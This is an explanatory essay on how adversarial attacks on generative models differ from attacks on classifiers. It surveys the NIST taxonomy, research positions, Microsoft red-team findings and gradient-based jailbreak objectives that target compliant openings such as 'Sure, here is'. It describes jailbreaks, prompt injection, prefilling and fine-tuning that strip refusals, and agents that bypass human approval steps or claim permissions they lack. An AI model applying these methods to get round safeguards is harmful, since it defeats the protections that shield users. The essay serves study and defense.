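# How attacks on generative models differ from attacks on classifiers

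## What classifiers and generative models learn, and what there is to attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Its early targets were mostly classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and everything else. Since chatbots and image generators came into wide use, much of the work has shifted to generative models, which learn a probability distribution over text, images or other data and produce new samples from it. Some older attacks work on these models almost unchanged, while others have no obvious counterpart. How much the two targets differ depends first on what each learns.

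### Labels and distributions

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label y. A rule then turns those probabilities into an answer, usually by picking the most probable label. The spam filter has two classes, so under this rule it answers "spam" when p(spam|x) is above one half. The inputs where p(spam|x) equals one half form the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes. This procedure does not measure how common or plausible x is. An image classifier assigns a probability for "cat" to both a photograph of a cat and a square of random static, and in both cases the probabilities over all the labels add up to one.

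A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of the data, or more often p(x|prompt), the probability of an output given what the user typed. Its outputs are samples from that estimate, its learned distribution, which can differ from both the training data and the world the data came from.

A language model builds its distribution in small steps. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

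p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the software draws one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous each draw is. The network gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

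p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the" and only three tokens are in play: "tea" with a score of 2, "wine" with 1 and "sand" with 0. At T = 1 "tea" has a probability of 67 percent and "sand" 9 percent. At T = 0.5 the figures are 87 and under 2 percent, and at T = 2 they are 51 and 19. As T approaches zero the top token wins every time. At ordinary settings the same prompt can give a different text on each run, which a classifier with fixed weights normally does not do.

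Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developers add random noise to images in small steps until nothing recognizable remains, and they teach a network to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove a little of it, until a picture is left. A text prompt is an extra input at every step and steers the result toward images that match it. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so here too the output is a draw from a learned distribution, although the procedure doesn't directly give the probability of a finished image.

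### Two clusters of points

A toy example with 200 points on a plane, half blue and half red, illustrates the contrast. The blue points scatter around (−2, 0) and the red ones around (2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Each point has a horizontal position h and a vertical position v.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that output probabilities, fits a line between the clusters. Ignoring sampling error, the line is h = 0, and the probability that a point is red is 1/(1 + e^(−4h)). A two-part Gaussian mixture is a generative model of the same points. It describes each color as a bell-shaped distribution with a center, a spread in each direction and a share of the total, here one half. To sample from it, a program picks one of the two colors with equal probability and then draws a point from that color's distribution.

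One kind of attack targets the line. The classifier gives a red point at (0.5, 0) an 88 percent probability of being red. Moving the point 0.6 to the left lowers that probability to 40 percent, so the answer changes to blue although the point has hardly moved. The moved point is an adversarial example, an input altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The distance from a point to the line is a fair measure of how hard the attack is.

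An attacker who can submit points and read back labels can also find the line. They can take a point labeled red and one labeled blue, test the midpoint, and keep halving the gap to locate a point on the line. Two such points determine it. But the line reveals very little about the data. Moving both clusters up by a hundred units leaves the classifier unchanged, including its probabilities. So does moving the centers out to −8 and 8 and doubling the spread. The classifier also gives the point (0.5, 40), which is far from anything in the data, the same 88 percent chance of being red, although the mixture's density there has more than three hundred zeros after the decimal point.

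An attacker can learn more from the mixture. After 400 samples, roughly 200 from each heap, the attacker can place each center to within about 0.07 in either direction, and so knows where the training data lay. If the mixture has a third heap that the fitting program can place freely, that heap can shrink onto a single training point, because doing so raises the probability of the data without limit. Samples from the third heap then reproduce the point almost exactly. This is a toy case of memorization, in which a model encodes particular training data in a way that gives them unusually high probability.

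Changing what the mixture does requires a different approach, because there is no line to push a point across. Suppose the owner does not want the model to produce red points and cuts the red heap's share from one half to one in a thousand. An attacker who draws a thousand samples still has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one red point. Now suppose users may also state a condition, which is roughly what a prompt is, and the attacker asks only for points with h above 2. Red points are rare overall, but blue points almost never have h that high, so about 94 percent of the points that come back are red.

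Poisoning, or tampering with training data, also affects the classifier and the mixture differently. If an attacker adds ten red points scattered around (2, 10) to the training set, the classifier's line barely moves, because those points are already far over on the red side. In the mixture, the red heap's center rises by about 0.9 and its vertical spread roughly triples, and the model starts producing points where the original data had none. A few mislabeled points close to the line would harm the classifier more than these ten do.

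### What the attacker knows

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may only be able to send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. The white-box assumption is very strong, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

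With the line, a white-box attacker can read the coefficients and calculate the smallest change that moves an input across it, while a black-box attacker has to search for that change. With the mixture, a white-box attacker can read the centers without drawing any samples. They can also compute the density at any point, which helps them work out whether a record they already hold was in the training data.

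Black-box access also varies. A classifier may return only a label, or a label with a confidence. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to generative models can differ in whether users can change the temperature or bias the scores of particular tokens, and in whether the service returns the tokens' log probabilities along with the text. Each of these options widens the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or learn something from it. A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

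### Where the two kinds overlap

A language model performs classification each time it picks its next token. The text so far is an input x, and the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 tokens, is a fixed set of classes y. The distinction is therefore less clean than the toy example suggests, and some attacks exploit this directly. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that search for a prompt that will make the model open its answer with a word such as "Sure", on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. This is much like pushing a point over a classifier's decision boundary, with one token as the target class.

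Generating text differs from a single classification in two ways. First, each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next choice, and the user receives the whole text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can list the right or harmful ones as one can list a classifier's labels. Second, the model samples each token. At a temperature near zero, every step has a boundary where one token overtakes another as the most probable. At higher temperatures, an attack can succeed by making a bad token more likely, even if it never becomes the most probable one.

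The overlap runs the other way as well. A generative model can classify, by Bayes' rule:

p(red | x) = p(x | red) × p(red) / p(x)

Applying this formula to the two heaps, with a share of one half each, gives 1/(1 + e^(−4h)), the same line as before. Anyone who has the mixture can therefore derive the classifier, but nobody can recover the heaps from the line. Some researchers have hoped that classifiers built this way would resist adversarial examples better, since a model with a density can flag the absurd point at (0.5, 40). Classifying with a large language model is less formal, since a user can just ask it whether a film review is favorable.

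### NIST's two lists of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues divide their taxonomy into generative AI and predictive AI, which includes classifiers and models that predict a number. They write that most predictive models "learn only a decision boundary", and give logistic regression, support vector machines and convolutional neural networks as examples. That is accurate for a support vector machine, which fits only a separating surface. It is a little too strong for logistic regression, which also outputs probabilities, such as 88 percent at h = 0.5 and 99.97 percent at h = 2 in the toy example. A classifier can also retain traces of its training data. The taxonomy cites work by Haim and colleagues, who reconstructed training examples from the parameters of a neural network classifier. The remark therefore describes a classifier's task well enough, but it is a poor description of what the weights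 of a large network contain.

Attacks have four possible goals. An integrity attack makes a system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants, as when a classifier labels the red point blue. A privacy attack leaks restricted information about the training data, the model's parameters or, in generative systems, documents the model can read. An availability attack keeps other users from getting timely service. The fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative models. The attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the model's use, for instance by extracting red points from the mixture after the owner has suppressed them. Misuse hardly arises for the line, because it can only return "red" or "blue" and neither output is harmful.

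The 2024 edition of the taxonomy called this last class abuse. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev said the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and match other standards. The class now includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training.

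The index at the front of the taxonomy gives each attack a number. These are its main entries, without the variants:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Predictive list | Generative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training examples | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted poisoning | Poisons training to change the response to a few chosen inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants a trigger that later sets off a chosen behavior | Yes | Yes |
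| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model itself, for example before a customer downloads it | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given item was in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Yes | No |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that drive up computing time and energy use | Yes | No |
| Model extraction | Works out the architecture or parameters | Yes | No |
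| Data reconstruction | Rebuilds training records | Yes | No |
| Property inference | Infers a general fact about the training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute | Yes | No |
| Prompt injection, direct or indirect | Overrides the instructions a model should follow | No | Yes |
| Prompt extraction | Obtains hidden instructions written by the application's designer | No | Yes |
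| Data extraction | Gets the model to output sensitive data from its training or its current context | No | Yes |

Counting variants, the predictive list has fifteen separate numbers and the generative list thirteen, and only five appear in both. The lists make the attacks look more different than they are, because the generative list omits several that also bear on generative models. Vassilev and colleagues write in the body of the taxonomy that model extraction applies to generative AI, and they cite a case in which researchers recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models through queries alone. They also describe injected prompts that set a model to work on a time-consuming task, which is close to an energy-latency attack. NIST names evasion among the attacks on generative AI in its announcement of the report. The report's web page also carries a notice, dated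 June 3, 2025, of an error on the page where the index begins, which is a smaller reason for caution.

The "No" entries in the predictive column are harder to dismiss. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs control over resources, such as web pages or documents, that the model will take in while running, a capability the taxonomy lists only for generative systems. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. This results from how these systems take input, not from their learning p(x) instead of p(y|x).

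NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next edition took longer and is still a draft, dated November 9, 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) keeps the old title and describes its scope in nearly the same words, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The change follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The draft focuses on agentic systems, which are models that carry out tasks by taking their own actions, and NIST (2026) announced a separate new index of attacks on them. The agency is taking comments until December 18, 2026, so the March 2025 lists remain the latest final version.

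## Three views of how deep the difference goes

The toy example shows that a line and a mixture give attackers different targets, but not how much this matters for real systems. Some researchers hold that generative models pose a new and harder problem. Others think the problem is the same one classifiers posed, and that researchers are repeating the same mistakes in studying it. Many people who test products for a living think the type of model matters less than the software around it.

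### The case for a new and harder problem

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), four researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, make the fullest case that the problem is new. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that the field's problems have become "harder to define, solve and evaluate". (ML is machine learning, and LLMs are large language models.)

They compare this with a standard test of image classifiers. A researcher takes photographs that the classifier labels correctly, lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 on a 255-point scale, or about 3 percent, and counts how often the classifier then gets the label wrong. Everyone knows the goal, the limit and the scoring method before the attack starts. After a decade of work, the problem remains largely unsolved. They argue that if the field can't solve this toy problem, it has little hope of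 solving one that nobody can state precisely.

Anyone can see the error when a classifier labels a cat as a dog, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers at first looked for matching phrases in the output to decide whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Most now ask another language model to judge, which can also make mistakes. It is also unclear which attacks should count. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output, but learns nothing and exposes no weakness worth fixing.

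Questions about training data have also become vaguer. A researcher can check a membership inference attack on an image classifier by retraining the model without the picture in question. A language model may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia pages alone, so a correct summary doesn't prove that the book was in the training data, and retraining a large model to find out is impractical. Unlearning has changed in a similar way. For a classifier, it means removing the influence of a given record from the trained model, and exact methods exist. With language models, developers want to remove a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping related ordinary biology.

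### What limits the attacker

The paper's central contrast is in the limit on the attacker. A classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so the attacker has to change the input without changing the correct answer. Limiting the size of the change is a simple way to ensure this. In the toy example, a move of 0.6 fooled the classifier, but a move of three units would have put the red point well inside the blue heap, where "blue" is a reasonable answer. Similarly, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog does not fool a classifier that then answers "dog".

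Let y(x) be the correct label of x, and C(x) the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. A robust classifier f then satisfies

f(x′) = y(x) for every x and every x′ in C(x)

This requirement is fair only if every x′ in C(x) has the same correct label as x. Small changes nearly always preserve that label, so nobody has to relabel the altered pictures by hand.

A rule against certain outputs has another form. If H is the set of outputs that a model should never produce, the requirement is

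output(x) is not in H, for every x

Here the attacker has no correct answer to preserve, so nothing defines C(x). The prompt can be a role-play, a very long document or a string of gibberish. Rando and colleagues write that "harmful generations should never occur", whatever the input.

The attacker may even change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. This would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, because anyone can make one inaccurate by retraining it badly. But when a language model's weights are public, fine-tuning can remove its refusals while keeping the knowledge the attacker wants.

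The contrast is the strongest part of the paper, but it is less sharp than the two formulas suggest. Rando and colleagues elsewhere describe safety properties as "context-dependent", and in their own example of the pasted passage, an output in H is hardly a failure. Developers also want the model to be useful. A model that refuses every request satisfies the second formula, whereas no constant answer satisfies the first. Once a model must help a chemistry student and refuse someone building a weapon, the right response depends on the input again, and the model needs something like a decision boundary between prompts. There is still no natural neighborhood around each prompt, since two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common.

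### Harder to solve and to evaluate

Attacking an image classifier is largely a matter of calculation. A program computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel so that the loss rises fastest. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a word can only be replaced by another word. Harm also has no formula whose gradient a program could follow, so programs maximize a substitute, such as the probability that the answer opens with "Sure". Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than programs do, the reverse of what happened with image classifiers. The comparison they cite dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover today's attack programs.

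This is also a problem for defenders. They test defenses with strong automatic attacks, and if such an attack fails, the defense is probably good. But if the best attacks depend on human ingenuity, a failure may only mean that the tester didn't think of the right attack. Defenders also can't use a certified defense, a mathematical proof that no change within the limit alters the answer, because they have no such limit to work with. They can still train the model on known attacks or on disturbances to its internal representations, put a filter around it, or randomly alter its inputs, but nobody can calculate how much security these measures provide.

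The damage a defense does to a model's performance is hard to measure too. With a classifier, a researcher checks whether accuracy on a test set has dropped. A language model has an open-ended range of uses, and a defense may impair some that nobody thought to test. Many of the most important models are also commercial services that their owners update without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

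Rando and colleagues check six areas of research for seven such difficulties and find that the number varies by area. Poisoning has all seven. Language models go through several stages of training, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. A clean comparison would also require training a large model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars. Membership inference has only three, none of which concerns finding attacks or building defenses. In prompt injection, the attacker often has a clear goal, such as making an assistant send an email, and a tester can check whether the email was sent.

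### The case for an old problem in a new form

Soon after the first successful automated jailbreaks, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) saw a risk of "repeating the same pattern of faulty defense evaluations" in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most new defenses for image classifiers had looked strong in the papers that introduced them but failed later, often against standard attacks that were already public. Schwinn and colleagues tested a language-model defense that had appeared, with a certified guarantee, a month after the attack it addressed. The guarantee depended on the attacker's prompt having a certain form, and they got past the defense by changing that form.

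They propose an old remedy, a complete threat model. A paper should state whether the developer's own instructions to the model are in place, how much of the prompt the attacker controls, how many tokens the attacker may change, and whether the goal is one exact response or any harmful one. It should also state whether the attacker works on text at all. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead adjust the numbers that represent the words inside the network. These numbers vary continuously, as pixels do, so gradient methods work well on them. Part of the difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe therefore comes from text itself. A spammer looking for wording that will get an email past a filter can't change the text in arbitrarily small steps either.

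Researchers doubted that the bounded attacker was realistic even for image classifiers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who in the real world would attack a classifier with changes too small to see. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker receives an input they did not choose and has to change it without anyone noticing. A slightly freer one may make visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it.

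Other attackers build their input from scratch. Some of these inputs have to look ordinary to a bystander, as when a banned visitor in disguise has to pass both a face recognition camera and a guard. Others have to carry a payload, such as the advertisement in spam or the working code in malware. The least restricted attacker, such as a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition, can present any input. Gilmer and colleagues offered plausible cases for every type except the most restricted, for which they "were unable to find a compelling example". Yet well over fifty recent papers on defenses had used rules closest to that type.

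A common motivation for this research was the possibility that an attacker could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The size of a change is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but is usually a large change by the standard measures. They also tested the leading defense for a handwritten-digit classifier, a defense nobody had broken within its stated limit. It failed every time when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Without any knowledge of the model, they could also fool the classifier by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six queries.

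In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier errs 5 percent of the time, fourteen tries give a better than even chance of success. Many defenses against small changes raised the ordinary error rate and so made this attack easier. The same arithmetic applies to drawing from the mixture until a suppressed red point turns up, which suggests that treating safety as a rate is not unique to generative models. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, gave ordinary errors less weight. He argued in a separate subsection that for security it matters more whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

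On this account, the limit on the attacker was a convention that made research manageable, and people who attack real classifiers never followed it. Rando and colleagues largely accept this. They cite the 2018 paper and call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. But accepting this narrows the contrast they draw between attacks on classifiers and attacks on generative models. A spammer and a jailbreaker can both write whatever they like, as long as the spammer's email contains the advertisement and the model's answer contains the forbidden material. The important difference is that the spammer already has the advertisement, while the jailbreaker often lacks what they want from the model. This difference depends on what the model knows and has little to do with how far an attacker may alter an input.

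Rando and colleagues also report objections to their position. One is that the field looks stuck because it has finally moved from toy exercises to real security problems. Researchers could set up a toy problem for language models too, for instance by limiting attackers to a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen not to.

Another objection is that a ban may be easier to enforce if it ignores context, which would reverse the central contrast. An image classifier must keep the answer "guacamole" available for pictures of guacamole without ever giving it for pictures of cats, whereas a model that should never explain how to make explosives could in principle lose that ability altogether. Some researchers have tried to find and block directions in a network's internal activity that precede harmful output. Rando and colleagues are not persuaded, because a user can split a harmful request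 into harmless-looking questions, and because similar detectors once seemed to work against altered images until new attacks defeated them. The second reason assumes that language models will repeat the history of classifiers, an assumption shared by people who see an old problem.

Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but maintain that the worst case has barely improved.

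### A measure that stops working

Schwinn later moved some way toward the view that the problem has become harder. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness by the largest change in a model's output that a permitted change in its input can cause:

δ*(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′))

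where d is the distance between two outputs. A successful attack shows that δ* is at least a certain size, and a certificate shows that it is no larger than some bound. For a classifier, d can be 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ. For a language model, f(x) is a whole distribution over possible texts, and no standard distance captures differences in meaning. Letting C(x) contain every prompt doesn't help, because the formula would then count it against a model that it answers different questions differently.

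Researchers have also lost a useful check on their experiments. An attacker who can change an image without limit can substitute another image, so the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so a failure doesn't show that the test is faulty. The 2025 paper does mention that many attack programs now use one language model to attack another, so the search may become easier as models improve.

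Outside researchers may also do less to correct mistakes. Researchers broke more than fifty published defenses for earlier models, but Schwinn and colleagues doubt that many will have the money or incentive to repeat this with large language models.

Even so, they propose a solution from the study of classifiers, which is to make the problem small enough to measure. Researchers could test whether a model will use slurs, which a program can detect fairly reliably, and leave harm in general for other work. Or they could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, then see whether an attack can obtain the key. They would know in advance that a successful input exists, so they could attribute any failure to the attack.

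The stop sign example raises an objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss, that success on a simplified exercise may mean little against an attacker who ignores its rules. They also argue that language models give defenders more to inspect. A classifier returns only a label, which reveals almost nothing, whereas a language model returns text that a filter can interpret and block. In their account, filters on inputs and outputs have performed well in experiments, while attempts to detect small changes to images mostly failed.

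### The case that the surrounding system matters more

Gilmer and colleagues noted that the best defense may lie outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant that announces every command it receives is harder to abuse, whatever mistakes its model makes. Professional testers of generative products have since developed this idea much further.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their weaknesses. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 percent of the products were apps and features, 24 percent models, 16 percent plugins and 15 percent copilots, which are assistants built into other software.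 About three quarters were therefore more than a bare model.

One of the team's lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing classifier, a program that detects sites built to steal passwords. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The red team had similar success against generative models. One model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused typed requests for illegal material, but often complied when the request appeared as writing in an image. Simple methods worked against both kinds of model, as one would expect if attackers look for the easiest method that works.

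Some attacks don't involve the model. One video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video library. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal resources, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The product's owners updated the library and isolated it from the network. A video classifier that used the same version of the library would have had the same vulnerability.

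Another of their examples is less clear-cut. Researchers reconstructed the encrypted replies of commercial assistants by observing token lengths. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the attack exploited no weakness in the model and that only safer transmission could prevent it. But the method needs a reply of many tokens, and a service that returns a single label would reveal much less to an eavesdropper.

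The red team treats some models differently from others. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise defenders to assume that a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that it will reveal any private information in its input. They also note that testers can usually reproduce and explain ordinary security flaws, whereas a prompt that produces harmful text once may not do so again, and nobody may know why it worked. In a test for gender bias, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labeled the pictures by hand.

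Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect any defense to be complete. They cite theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any output a language model has some chance of producing. They therefore want to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They hope that prompt injection can be largely contained by layers of defense, as happened with the buffer overflow, a memory error that plagued software in the early 2000s. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have protected users from harmful content, but they worry that complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing those systems properly.

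The evidence from Microsoft is slanted. The team grew out of ordinary security testing and mostly examines finished products, so it was likely to find faults in the software around the model. The paper offers lessons and five case studies, but no count of how often each kind of weakness caused harm.

Later reports from practitioners suggest the same. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an article from the law firm ZwillGen, compares testing agents to an end-to-end security assessment. The subtitle of *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls AI red-teaming "a Domain-Specific Evolution of Cyber Red-Teaming".

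Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven kinds of failure to the company's list, based on another year of tests, this time on deployed agents. Testers succeeded most consistently by bypassing the steps where a person should approve an agent's actions. Some failures arise only between components or over time. For example, one agent may claim permissions it doesn't have, and the agent assigning the work may accept the claim. An attacker may also introduce material early in a long session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will miss such failures.

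Yet most of them are hard to imagine with a classifier in the agent's place. A malicious plugin for an agent may contain no harmful code, only a description that the model reads as an instruction. An agent may also disclose its tools and internal rules when someone asks, which gives a black-box attacker much of what a white-box attacker would know. Microsoft compares the false claim of permissions to the "confused deputy", an old software flaw in which a privileged program acts for someone who lacks those privileges, but notes that here ordinary language causes the confusion. Testers have good reason to examine the whole system, but many of the faults they find depend on a model that follows instructions in text.

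### What each view predicts

Most of these researchers accept part of what the others say, so comparing the views' predictions is more useful. In their strongest forms, the views imply different answers to six questions.

| Question | A new problem | An old problem in a new form | The system matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do attackers steer outputs? | With no natural limit on prompts, so each defense stops mainly the attacks its designers knew | With methods that carry over from classifiers, and programs will catch up with people as search improves | By the cheapest route, often through documents, tools and approval steps |
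| Is safety a rate? | Yes, but a measured rate says little about the worst prompt | Yes, as it already was for classifiers, whose ordinary errors an attacker can wait for | Yes, but the rate belongs to the whole product, and the attacker's cost matters more |
| How does training data leak? | The model outputs the data itself, so leaks are larger and harder to define | Memorization causes leaks in both kinds of model, and similar tests detect it | Documents and stored memory leak more than the model's weights do |
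| Where do false outputs come from? | From learning a distribution, with no counterpart in a classifier | From the same sources as classification errors | From the model, but they do damage mainly where people or programs act on them unchecked |
| How does poisoning work? | Attackers plant open-ended behaviors, and several stages of training make the effect hard to foresee | A trigger and a planted response work much as they do in a classifier | Attackers tamper with plugins, tool descriptions and stored memory more easily than with training data |
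| What happens when the two kinds of model work together? | A filter helps, but nobody can say how much | Attackers evade the filter as spammers evade theirs | Layers raise the attacker's cost, and only tests of the whole product show by how much |

The answers may support different views. For example, poisoning might work much as it does in a classifier, while leaks of training data might work differently. The predictions differ most on false outputs, which are classification errors under one view and something a classifier cannot produce under another.

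## Steering what a model outputs

If attacking generative models is essentially the same problem as attacking classifiers, the methods that fool classifiers should also steer chatbots with only minor changes, and a failure would suggest that the problem is new. Gradient attacks on image classifiers are a good starting point because researchers understand them well and have adapted them to language models almost term by term.

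### Many small pushes

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, whose sign decides the class. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may shift each input by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, all by the full 0.01, each shift adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add 1.0. In logistic regression, that could take the probability of a class from 38 to 62 percent. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03.

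*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form of this argument. If there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and each input can shift by at most ε, the score can move by up to εmn. This maximum grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each one stays the same, and a photograph has a great many inputs.

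A neural network isn't linear, but designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and his coauthors therefore treated the network as linear in the neighborhood of a given picture, which leads to this formula for the attacker's change η:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one gradient calculation per picture.

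On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, the method made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9 percent of the altered digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. People could still read the altered digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues added altered digits to the training data, the error rate on them fell to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change.

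Digits altered to fool the original network also fooled the retrained one 19.6 percent of the time, and digits altered to fool the retrained network fooled the original 40.9 percent of the time. An attack can therefore transfer, meaning an attacker can prepare it on a model they own and use it on one they can't inspect.

The linear explanation is in doubt. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the creases along different paths away from a picture. It found more creases in the fast gradient sign direction than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is nearly linear there. The attack works anyway, so its success is weak evidence of why networks are vulnerable.

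### From a wrong label to a compliant opening

The usual loss for a classifier is −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can instead lower that label's own loss. The published objective for language models has the same form. The attacker picks a short target text t₁, …, tₖ, such as "Sure, here is", and looks for an addition a to the request that minimizes

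−Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | request, a, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

This is the classifier's loss summed over a few tokens.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain that a short opening is a more convenient target than a full harmful answer because there is no single harmful answer to aim at, and checking a long one means generating it token by token and then calculating gradients back through every step. The whole loss for a fixed opening can be calculated in a single pass through the network. Targeting only the opening works because models that began with harmful text kept producing it without further help from the attacker.

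Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the safety-trained chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B and to the base version, which has had no safety training. The chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

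A base model has already learned from its training text that a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore get good results just by making a refusing opening very likely. Qi and colleagues checked this by comparing the chat and base models' token probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

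Training encourages this shortcut. People who write sample answers don't usually write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for answers it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a compliant opening, so it rarely gets a bad score for continuing one.

Suppose a model opens compliantly in one of every thousand attempts and goes on to give a harmful answer in 60 percent of those cases. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.06 percent. An attack that raises the chance of a compliant opening to one half raises that rate to 30 percent, even if the model continues from those openings just as it did before. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate from near zero to over 50 percent. Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. After six training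 steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the largest changes were in the earliest tokens.

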